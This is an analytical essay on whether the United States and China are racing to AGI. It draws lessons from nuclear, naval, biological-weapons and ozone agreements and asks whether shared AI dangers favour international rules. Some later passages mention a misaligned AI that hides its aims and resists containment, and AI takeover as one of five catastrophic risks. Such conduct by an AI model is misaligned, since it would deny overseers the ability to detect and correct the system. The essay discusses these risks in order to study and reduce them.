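Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, is the best-known critic of the idea that the United States and China are racing to AGI. In The Wire China in September 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that China was not in such a race, and that American companies were racing each other and using the spectre of Chinese AGI to justify it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as writing that the story of a race between the two countries started as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one.

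Companies have used the idea of a race with China to argue for government support and looser regulation. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When California considered compulsory safety tests for powerful models in 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the 2025 Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times in support of its proposals, including faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules.

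Transformer, which collected these examples, is not neutral. The article's author wrote a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the publication's main funder also supported research groups that the article credits with shaping the Biden-era chip controls. Anthropic and Nvidia both cite China, Anthropic to argue for tighter chip controls and Nvidia to argue for looser ones. Companies plainly use the race to argue for what they already want, but this does not show that they invented the rivalry.

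Ó hÉigeartaigh's larger worry is that a false belief in a race could start one, which is how an assurance game goes wrong. Convincing Washington that Beijing is racing would be enough to make it race too, and Beijing would then have good reason to follow. The false belief could also weaken the people who argue for restraint. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. One Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line made life very hard for those in China who wanted safeguards.

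Defenders of a competitive policy reply that capabilities matter more than declared aims, because aims can change quickly while chips, engineers and laboratories take years to build. If Chinese models are only months behind, Beijing could decide to race and soon be a serious contender, and an adoption programme would already have trained many of the people it needed. The security dilemma applies here too, since American planners cannot verify what China's leaders intend, and Chinese planners have no better reason to trust an assurance from Washington that its aims are only commercial.

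The reply is strong on models but weak on computing power, where China would need years to close the gap whatever its leaders decided. It also does not justify treating a possible race as a current one. A government can prepare for a rival to change course by protecting its laboratories and watching for signs such as the rival pooling its chips. If it believes the rival is already racing, it may drop its own precautions, as earlier governments did because of mistaken intelligence.

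Some of the evidence from 2025 is also out of date. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that most of China's influential advisers were unconvinced that AGI was near. Fourteen months later, the Party's own journal published a discussion of an intelligence explosion. That might be the prophecy fulfilling itself, or Chinese officials might simply have watched AI improve. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence, and an expert panel convened by FAS warned against picturing a simple or symmetrical race. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two simultaneous races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. The first is clearly happening. In the second, the two governments are competing over chips, markets and military uses of AI, but only American leaders openly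 aim to win, and even they disagree about whether the goal is AGI.

### Europe, the Gulf and other middle powers

European leaders expect very capable AI soon, but Europe has little of its own. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said in 2025 that officials had once thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. A RAND Europe study by Negele and colleagues, first published in December 2025, found European models 6 to 12 months behind the best. Europe hosted only 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, paid much more for electricity than the United States, and employed few of the top researchers.

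Europe has some leverage, above all through the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But Negele and colleagues judge that Europe's main levers give it limited influence. They fear it will have to choose between depending heavily on foreign AI and becoming economically and strategically marginal. Their main recommendation is that the European Commission's president order a report on preparing for AGI, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

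The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and energy, and according to the Middle East Institute, each wants its own AI industry and the leading place in the region. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres showed that hosting them can make a country a target. Both countries also still need American permission to import the best chips. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer qualifies as an American-owned company.

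Taiwan is the exception, because both superpowers depend on it. Its leading chipmaker, TSMC, manufactures the processors that American AI companies need, and its government restricts TSMC from moving its most advanced production methods abroad. But Feifei Hung of the Asia Society, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, sees Taiwan's freedom to act shrinking as China tries to rely less on foreign chips and Washington treats the island's security as something to bargain over.

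## What happened after earlier breakthroughs?

The atomic bomb is the nearest precedent for AGI or a code-breaking quantum computer. Scientists warned of it years before it existed, fear of a rival drove the work, and the United States built it first. Influential Americans then seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly. That is one reason *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the bomb's early years for lessons about AI.

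### A race against a stalled programme

In the winter of 1938–39 chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms can split when neutrons hit them. Within eighteen months physicists knew that each split released energy and more neutrons, which could split further atoms in a chain reaction. Britain and the United States began work on a bomb because they feared that Germany would build one. Several of the scientists who pressed for this work, including Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, were émigrés of Jewish descent (Wellerstein 2015, *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*).

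Their fear was reasonable at first. The historian Mark Walker finds that the German and American projects had achieved similar results up to the summer of 1942. But when German Army Ordnance asked its scientists about a weapon, they answered that a bomb was possible in principle but would take enormous resources and could not be ready soon. According to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, the army kept the uranium work at laboratory scale, while Germany spent roughly as much on rockets as the Americans spent on the bomb. In June 1942 the leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, told a military delegation that he doubted a bomb was feasible, and the idea went no further (Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*). Research on reactors continued, but Germany never built the factories needed for a bomb.

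The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Its leaders had little firm evidence about Germany's bomb program until November 1944, when Alsos, an intelligence team following the Allied armies, found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had done. The project did not slow down. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because he no longer saw a reason to build it. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the United States tested a bomb in July, and in August it destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

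Correcting the mistake about Germany changed little because the project had acquired other purposes. The government wanted to end the war with Japan, had to justify the project's cost, and expected the bomb to help in its dealings with the Soviet Union. German scientists had also pointed to a rival to win support. Walker reports that Heisenberg argued successfully for more research on the grounds that the Americans were probably working on uranium too.

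### The plans of 1946

In September 1944 two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years. They wanted to share the basic science and let an international body inspect nuclear work everywhere, because they expected secrecy to cause an arms race with the Soviet Union. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had told President Roosevelt much the same. Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk.

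In January 1946 the State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, to work out how international control of atomic energy might operate. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants began by looking for a system of inspection but concluded that inspection alone would fail (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

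They started from the fact that making fuel for a power station and material for a bomb involves mostly the same steps. If countries kept their own plants and only promised not to build bombs, inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank, keep track of where scientists worked, and know as much about the technology as the people running it. Few good scientists would want such a job. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a strong reason to cheat too.

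Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would take over uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. Countries would keep only harmless activities, such as research with small reactors. An inspector who found a national enrichment plant would no longer need to work out what it was for, because its existence would break the rules. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, others could seize theirs, so no country would gain much of a head start in building bombs.

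The scheme relied on uranium being indispensable. Barnard and colleagues wrote that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay, iron or another common material. The scheme also relied on "denaturing", a treatment that was supposed to make nuclear fuel useless for bombs without spoiling it for power stations. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a determined country might reverse the treatment, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing does not work.

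President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and he changed the proposal. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes enforcement as the major change. The consultants had deliberately left out punishments to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union, but Baruch wanted fixed penalties that no member of the Security Council could block. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he told the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, leaving too little time for a long debate.

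Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, offered a draft treaty that reversed the order. States would first ban and destroy atomic weapons, then work out the means of control.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | An international authority owns mines and dangerous plants | The authority runs dangerous plants but leaves most mining to licensed firms | Each state keeps its own |
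| Inspection | Backs up international ownership | Also backs up ownership, and starts with a survey of raw materials | A committee works out the details |
| Punishment and veto | Not covered | Fixed penalties, with no veto | Each state punishes its own offenders, and the veto stays |
| American bombs | Given up in stages, with no date | Given up once controls work | Destroyed within three months |

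### Why the talks failed

Each side's timetable required the other to take the first large risk. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits early on, while the United States could go on making bombs until the controls were working. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, privately compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. This was a commitment problem, because neither government could credibly promise to do its part later.

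An inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown the American air force which Soviet factories to bomb, at a time when some Americans openly favoured a preventive attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have told the Americans enough without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. Soviet officials also expected, with some reason, that Americans would control any UN agency. Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico all supported the American plan on the day Gromyko spoke, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946).

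Neither government wanted an agreement very much. The United States was sending its soldiers home and saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe. Many American officials also expected the monopoly to last, so they saw little reason to give it up. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, described the industrial contest as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation" and thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium.

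Joseph Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Soviet diplomacy was more flexible than it looked at the time. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files showing that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, partly in response to American criticism. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

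Baruch and Gromyko argued about the veto more than anything else, although it was the least important issue. As Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could only threaten war, and they could do that whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was vital, which made it hard to drop.

Historians disagree about how much such mistakes mattered. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, criticises American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have been enough, and that success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's early death, less conflict over Europe, or two countries of roughly equal strength. Their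 account is more convincing, because a better American offer would still have had to stop a Soviet programme already under way. But they acknowledge that they know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and that one large shock could have changed the result.

At the end of December 1946, ten members of the Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report based on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice meant that the Soviet Union would veto it in the Security Council. Diplomats kept talking until November 1949.

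### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test and almost five years after Bush and Conant's warning. The United States then had to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which fuses light atoms and can be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb.

Most of the US government's scientific advisers on nuclear weapons, led by Oppenheimer, opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join the United States in a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would not have required laboratory inspections, the main obstacle to agreement in 1946, because a hydrogen bomb had to be tested and other countries could detect a large test from far away. The United States never made the offer, and in January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue.

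The Soviet Union might well have refused to forgo the hydrogen bomb, since its scientists had already begun work on one. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, thought Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. The two countries had fewer than 20 atomic bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

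### Agreements after the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries came close to war. One of Nikita Khrushchev's most important messages took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in full. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, known as the hotline. It used teleprinters, because people choose their words more carefully in writing and translators need time. The hotline didn't require either side to give up weapons or accept inspections, so it was the easiest agreement to reach.

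The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in August 1963. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had tried to ban all nuclear tests, but the Americans wanted foreign inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors at least seven times a year, and the Soviets offered three visits. The three countries therefore left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes, and banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which each side could detect for itself. The treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout, but weapons development continued, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

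Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Neither superpower wanted that, so they worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Other members promised not to build any, accepted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Only four countries besides the original five have nuclear weapons today: India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which left it in 2003. Besides the treaty, American and Soviet promises to protect allies also did much to slow the spread.

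Talks in Helsinki and Vienna led to the first limits on the superpowers' own forces in May 1972. One agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years, at about 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. The Americans accepted the lower number because they had more bombers and were ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, allowed each country only two small sites for shooting down incoming missiles. A good missile defence would have weakened the other side's second-strike capability and given it a reason to build more missiles.

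Conditions had changed a great deal between 1946 and 1972. Each side could now destroy the other even after being attacked, so a rival that cheated by building a few extra missiles would gain very little. Satellites could count missile silos without inspectors entering the country. The governments also asked for much less than Baruch had. They wanted to limit the number of weapons rather than abolish them, and neither side had to disarm first.

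Clement Zablocki, a congressman who wrote the foreword to Wu's study in August 1972, hoped that the arms race might soon end. But the missile agreement did not limit warheads, and the United States and the Soviet Union fitted more of them to each missile. Benson (2026), in *U.S. and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires*, credits the 1972 agreements and their successors with largely preventing an unrestrained build-up. The agreements may have made the build-up smaller, but the world's stockpile kept growing, to about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and was not cut deeply until the Cold War was ending.

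### What was left after New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads (RAND, *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe*, 2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits informally, but the United States had not replied by then (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026).

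Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and Benson reports that he wanted it to include China. In February the United States and Russia were not negotiating one, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites a press report that they might still observe the limits without a treaty, though neither president had agreed. The United States and the Soviet Union did this after the 1972 missile agreement expired in 1977, keeping to its limits for years on the basis of parallel statements. Without inspectors or data exchanges, however, each side has to guess more about the other's warheads, because satellites cannot see them inside a missile.

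The hotline, the partial test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty are all still in force. They require less of the superpowers than New START did. The hotline helps the superpowers communicate, the test ban prohibits tests they have not needed for decades, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrains other countries.

### What rivals could and could not count

Britain's launch of the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906 set off a shipbuilding race with Germany that neither country's diplomats could stop. In 1912 and 1913 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Royal Navy, proposed a pause in construction, but Germany saw this as an attempt to preserve Britain's lead. The First World War ended that race. Afterwards the United States, Britain and Japan began a new one, which all three found hard to afford.

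Britain, the United States and Japan ended their battleship race in Washington in February 1922, with a treaty that France and Italy also signed. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the signatories scrapped dozens of ships. The treaty needed no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build in a dockyard that foreign naval officers could watch. During the negotiations, American code-breakers were reading Japan's instructions to its delegates, so the Americans knew that Japan would accept three-fifths of their tonnage even though it was asking for seven-tenths.

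The limits held for battleships, but navies began to compete in large cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not restrict. Cheating was difficult because ships were easy to count, but a dissatisfied country could still leave. Japan, which resented its lower share, gave notice in 1934 and was free of the limits by 1937.

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, *Sputnik*, in October 1957, Americans could see that Soviet engineers had a powerful rocket but not how many missiles they were building. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Some American intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles by the early 1960s, and Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap".

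Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead in intercontinental missiles. In 1961 the Soviet Union had about four launchers for them and the United States had dozens. The United States still went ahead with more than 1,000 missiles, partly because the air force wanted even more and Kennedy's officials thought Congress would not accept fewer. As with the Manhattan Project, the build-up began because of bad information, and the correction came too late to stop it.

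In October 1961 an American official announced publicly how far ahead the United States was in nuclear weapons, which made the Soviet Union more anxious. Khrushchev could no longer bluff about Soviet strength, and he probably sent missiles to Cuba a year later partly to repair this weakness cheaply. This only partly fits the findings of Emery-Xu and colleagues, which imply that openness should calm rivals who discover a wide gap. In this case, the rival that was behind had a quick way to narrow the gap.

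### One ban that failed and one that worked

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and its officials worried that germs could give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a similar scale. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans such weapons completely but provides no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council. The Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, could veto any action there, so Baruch's objection to the veto would have applied to this treaty too.

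The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Many of the Soviet scientists had assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

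Inspection might not have solved the problem. The same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and staff can destroy a site's stocks within hours. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, arguing that it would expose drug companies' secrets without catching determined cheats. But occasional visits would have made a programme as large as the Soviet one much harder to hide.

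The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Two chemists had warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. The original treaty required only a 50 percent cut by the end of the century, but governments then tightened it to require rich countries to stop nearly all production by 1996.

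By 1987 the companies had found substitutes for some uses, but replacements for refrigerators were still in development, so the common explanation that substitutes already existed is only partly true. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulations seemed unlikely, and returned to it when they seemed likely again. The prospect of a treaty therefore helped to produce the substitutes, and progress on them made governments willing to tighten the treaty.

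Countries also had unusually strong incentives to cooperate. American officials calculated that cutting CFCs would prevent enough skin cancers to justify the cost to the United States even if no other country made cuts. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out and later paid poorer countries to switch. Anyone could check the results by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

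### The five cases compared

| Case | How large and lasting was the lead? | Could rivals see it? | Could a defence cancel it? | Could outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Did it endanger its owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A four-year monopoly that fell well short of dominance | Tests and silos yes, early research no | No, but retaliation could deter an attack | Bombs yes, fuel plants often not | Yes, through fallout and accidents |
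| Battleships | Britain led Germany by about three years, then by numbers | Yes | Partly, with mines and submarines | Yes | Hardly |
| The missile gap | The Soviet lead did not exist | Not before satellites | No, but hardened silos and submarines protected retaliation | Only partly, since the same rocket launched satellites | Mainly by provoking a rival |
| Biological weapons | Unclear, since neither superpower used them in war | No | Partly, with vaccines and medicines | Rarely | Yes, as at Sverdlovsk |
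| CFCs | No military lead | Yes, in the air | Yes, with substitutes | Nearly all use was civilian | Yes, along with everyone else |

States mostly kept limits on things that outsiders could count or detect. Outsiders had no such way to check the ban on biological weapons, and one of its main sponsors broke it on a vast scale. But detection alone did not produce agreement, since Britain and Germany could see each other's battleships before 1914 and still did not agree to limit them. Governments also had to think that they would lose little by accepting a limit. In 1922 they were short of money, by 1972 extra missiles added little to deterrence, and in 1987 they expected substitutes for what they were giving up.

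Agreement came late in each of these cases. The Washington treaty came sixteen years after *Dreadnought*, the test ban eighteen years after the first atomic bomb, and the ozone treaty thirteen years after the first warning. None of these agreements stopped a great power from getting something it was determined to have. Governments sometimes acted earlier, as with the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, but the superpowers had little military use for such weapons.

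### Hindsight and the choice of cases

The idea that a frightening crisis leads to arms control depends heavily on the Cuban missile crisis having ended peacefully. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer talked him out of it. If he had fired, few people would now regard the crisis as the start of a safer period, so luck accounts for an unknown part of the nuclear record.

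The apparent causes of the 1972 agreements are also hard to separate. The superpowers reached equality and satellites arrived at about the same time as the cost of the Vietnam War and a bitter quarrel between the Soviet Union and China, which gave Moscow another reason to improve relations with Washington. Because governments tend to sign limits that they already find acceptable, the treaties that held are weak evidence of which limits they would refuse. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for restrictions on AI, treats the 1970s agreements as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate on threats to their existence. The rivals did cooperate in the 1970s, but without giving up the weapons that caused the threat.

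Replacing the ozone case with aviation would support a much less hopeful conclusion about dual-use technology. Zaidi and Dafoe think aviation is the next best comparison after the bomb. Between the world wars, reformers proposed putting aircraft under international control because the same industry could make airliners and bombers. Governments kept their air forces and used them to burn cities a few years later.

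### Where AGI and quantum computing differ

Efforts to control nuclear weapons could begin with uranium, which few industries needed in 1946. AGI has no raw material that is as easy to control. Advanced chips come closest, but they are already used across the economy, and better algorithms can reduce the number a task requires. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that private companies, not governments, lead AI development. They wrote in 2021 that AI was more open than nuclear technology had been, but that is less true now because leading companies keep their strongest models and much of their research to themselves.

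Another difference is that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, so rivals can agree to stop at roughly equal numbers. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. If there is none, a freeze would always require each side to give up something useful, and a deal like the one that worked for the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972 would be harder to reach.

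AGI might also be easier to steal than any earlier weapon. In 1946 Dean Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed to discuss its plan would save a capable rival at most one year out of five, because the rival would still have to build enormous factories. A thief who copied a finished AI model would need only the chips to run it. AGI could also endanger its owner in a different way. Anthrax can escape from a laboratory, but a misaligned AI might also hide its aims and resist attempts to contain it. The public had seen Hiroshima before Baruch spoke, whereas the worst harms people expect from AGI have not yet happened.

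Code-breaking by quantum computer is unusual because the defence, post-quantum cryptography, exists before the weapon. In that respect, the new encryption resembles the substitutes for CFCs. But using CFCs harmed everyone and released a gas that other countries could measure, whereas reading rivals' recorded messages harms only the targets and leaves no such trace. None of the five cases is a precedent for limiting a technology whose use is so hard to observe, although the new encryption also makes a limit less necessary.

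## Does a shared danger give rivals reason to agree on rules?

Advanced AI, unlike a code-breaking quantum computer, could harm every country, including the one that built it. Supporters of international rules base their argument on this difference.

1. Some of the harms that advanced AI could cause would fall on every country, whoever built the system.
2. Racing makes these harms more likely, because developers in a hurry take fewer precautions.
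3. No country can prevent them just by being careful itself.
4. Even rivals would therefore gain from limits that bind them all.

Suppose two countries each run a 5 percent risk of losing control of an AI system that would then harm everyone. The chance of at least one disaster is just under 10 percent. If one country makes its own system perfectly safe, it still faces the 5 percent risk from the other country's system, which it can reduce only by influencing what that country does.

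Even if all four steps are right, rivals have to find limits that both can accept. How hard that is depends on the danger, because loss of control, misuse by small groups and accidental escalation between armed forces require different rules.

### Loss of control

To prevent loss of control, governments would have to limit the most capable AI systems, or at least make developers stop when a system became too capable to manage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why the ability to stop matters. Safety research raises the level of capability that a developer can handle safely, while ordinary AI research raises the level its systems have reached. Testers try to find out when a system is about to exceed the safe level. Their warning is of little use to a developer that would lose too much by stopping,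 and competition increases that loss.

Faster progress also gives safety researchers less time to work with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs advanced AI, both to study and to do some of the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical research, but much of the protection countries need is political, and better AI cannot do much to speed up legislation or a treaty with China.

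Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five dangers, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. They are takeover by a misaligned AI, preventive war, the use of obedient AI to dominate everyone else, a series of smaller shocks that add up to a general collapse, and competition that pushes people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. Making AI do what its designers intend would directly prevent only the takeover.

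Countries could reduce the risk of losing control of AI without limiting anything. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues argue that governments have a similar reason to share methods of controlling AI, because no country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. In the example above, a careful country that shared its methods might remove much of the other's 5 percent risk. But a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably could also make it a better weapon, while a lock does much less to improve a nuclear weapon.

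### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would be against a country's own interests, even if its government cared only about national security. They assume, as supporters of a race must, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. If both assumptions are true, a country that races has to overcome three dangers.

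The first risk is that China launches a preventive attack, perhaps a limited strike that it hopes will not lead to nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this, but none of them justifies racing.

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing to build it.
- The United States might keep its project secret, but the data centres and their power use would be hard to hide.
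- China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

Espionage creates a similar dilemma for the United States. It gains no lasting lead if Chinese spies can steal the American system, but China has more reason to attack if they cannot.

The country might also lose control of what it built, which would be especially dangerous if the AI could defeat any army. Developing it fast enough to outrun every rival would make losing control more likely. Finally, the few people who controlled a superintelligence could use it to seize power in their own country. In the United States, this could end democracy even if the project was meant to protect it from China.

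Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival will go ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20 percent. An agreement would change that decision only if the United States trusted it to cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence by more than half.

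The argument is strongest against people such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expect a decisive advantage. It is weaker against a government that only wants to stay ahead in AI, which Katzke and Futerman accept a country can do without racing to superintelligence. In practice, staying ahead may be hard to separate from racing, because companies could reach superintelligence by improving ordinary products even if no government decided to race.

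Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the race would give a country a decisive advantage. They suggest that an AI might dominate rivals whose systems were many steps behind but not those only one step behind. Winning would then be worth less, but racing would be just as dangerous. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, and they consider such certainty unrealistic because each country's choice affects the other's. But a government that is nearly certain its rival will race faces much the same problem and is the most likely to race itself.

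### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner disputes the claim that racing makes disaster more likely. In 2024 he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could give up part of its lead to work on making superintelligence safe, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

Aschenbrenner is right that a developer with a six-month lead can pause for almost six months and still be first, but one level with its rivals risks its place by pausing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic and Sam Altman cut back development at OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Both companies were ahead of their Chinese competitors, so this is some evidence for Aschenbrenner's view. But Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might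 eventually pull ahead, so even a leader may not feel free to pause for long.

A lead helps only if it survives theft and sabotage and its owner is willing to use it up to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner's plan also requires China not to attack while the United States finishes its superintelligence. Washington would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules, or disarm it without unacceptable losses. The plan assumes that the American government would want to use up its lead on safety, and Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the Trump administration does.

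Aschenbrenner's argument therefore supports using an existing lead more than racing for a bigger one. If the United States speeds up to gain six months and China speeds up in response, both have less time for safety and the lead may not grow.

### Misuse by small groups

A terrorist group could use an AI system built in one country to attack people in any other. If American companies refuse to help with a biological weapon and a Chinese company does not, or the reverse, the group will use whichever system helps, so everyone's protection depends on the least careful developer.

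To reduce this danger, governments could agree on common tests before release, better protection against theft, and tighter security at biological laboratories. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) proposes that the United States and China start with the tests. They could compare how they organise "red teams", testers who try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the weakness. They would not share their methods for extracting sensitive information from a model, or specialist biological data that could make a model more dangerous.

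American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024 and achieved little. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Singer thinks talks have a better chance now because Chinese researchers take the risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark of Anthropic said its results were similar to his company's. Singer still opposes any deal that trades chips for safety promises, and considers a broad truce in AI competition neither realistic nor desirable.

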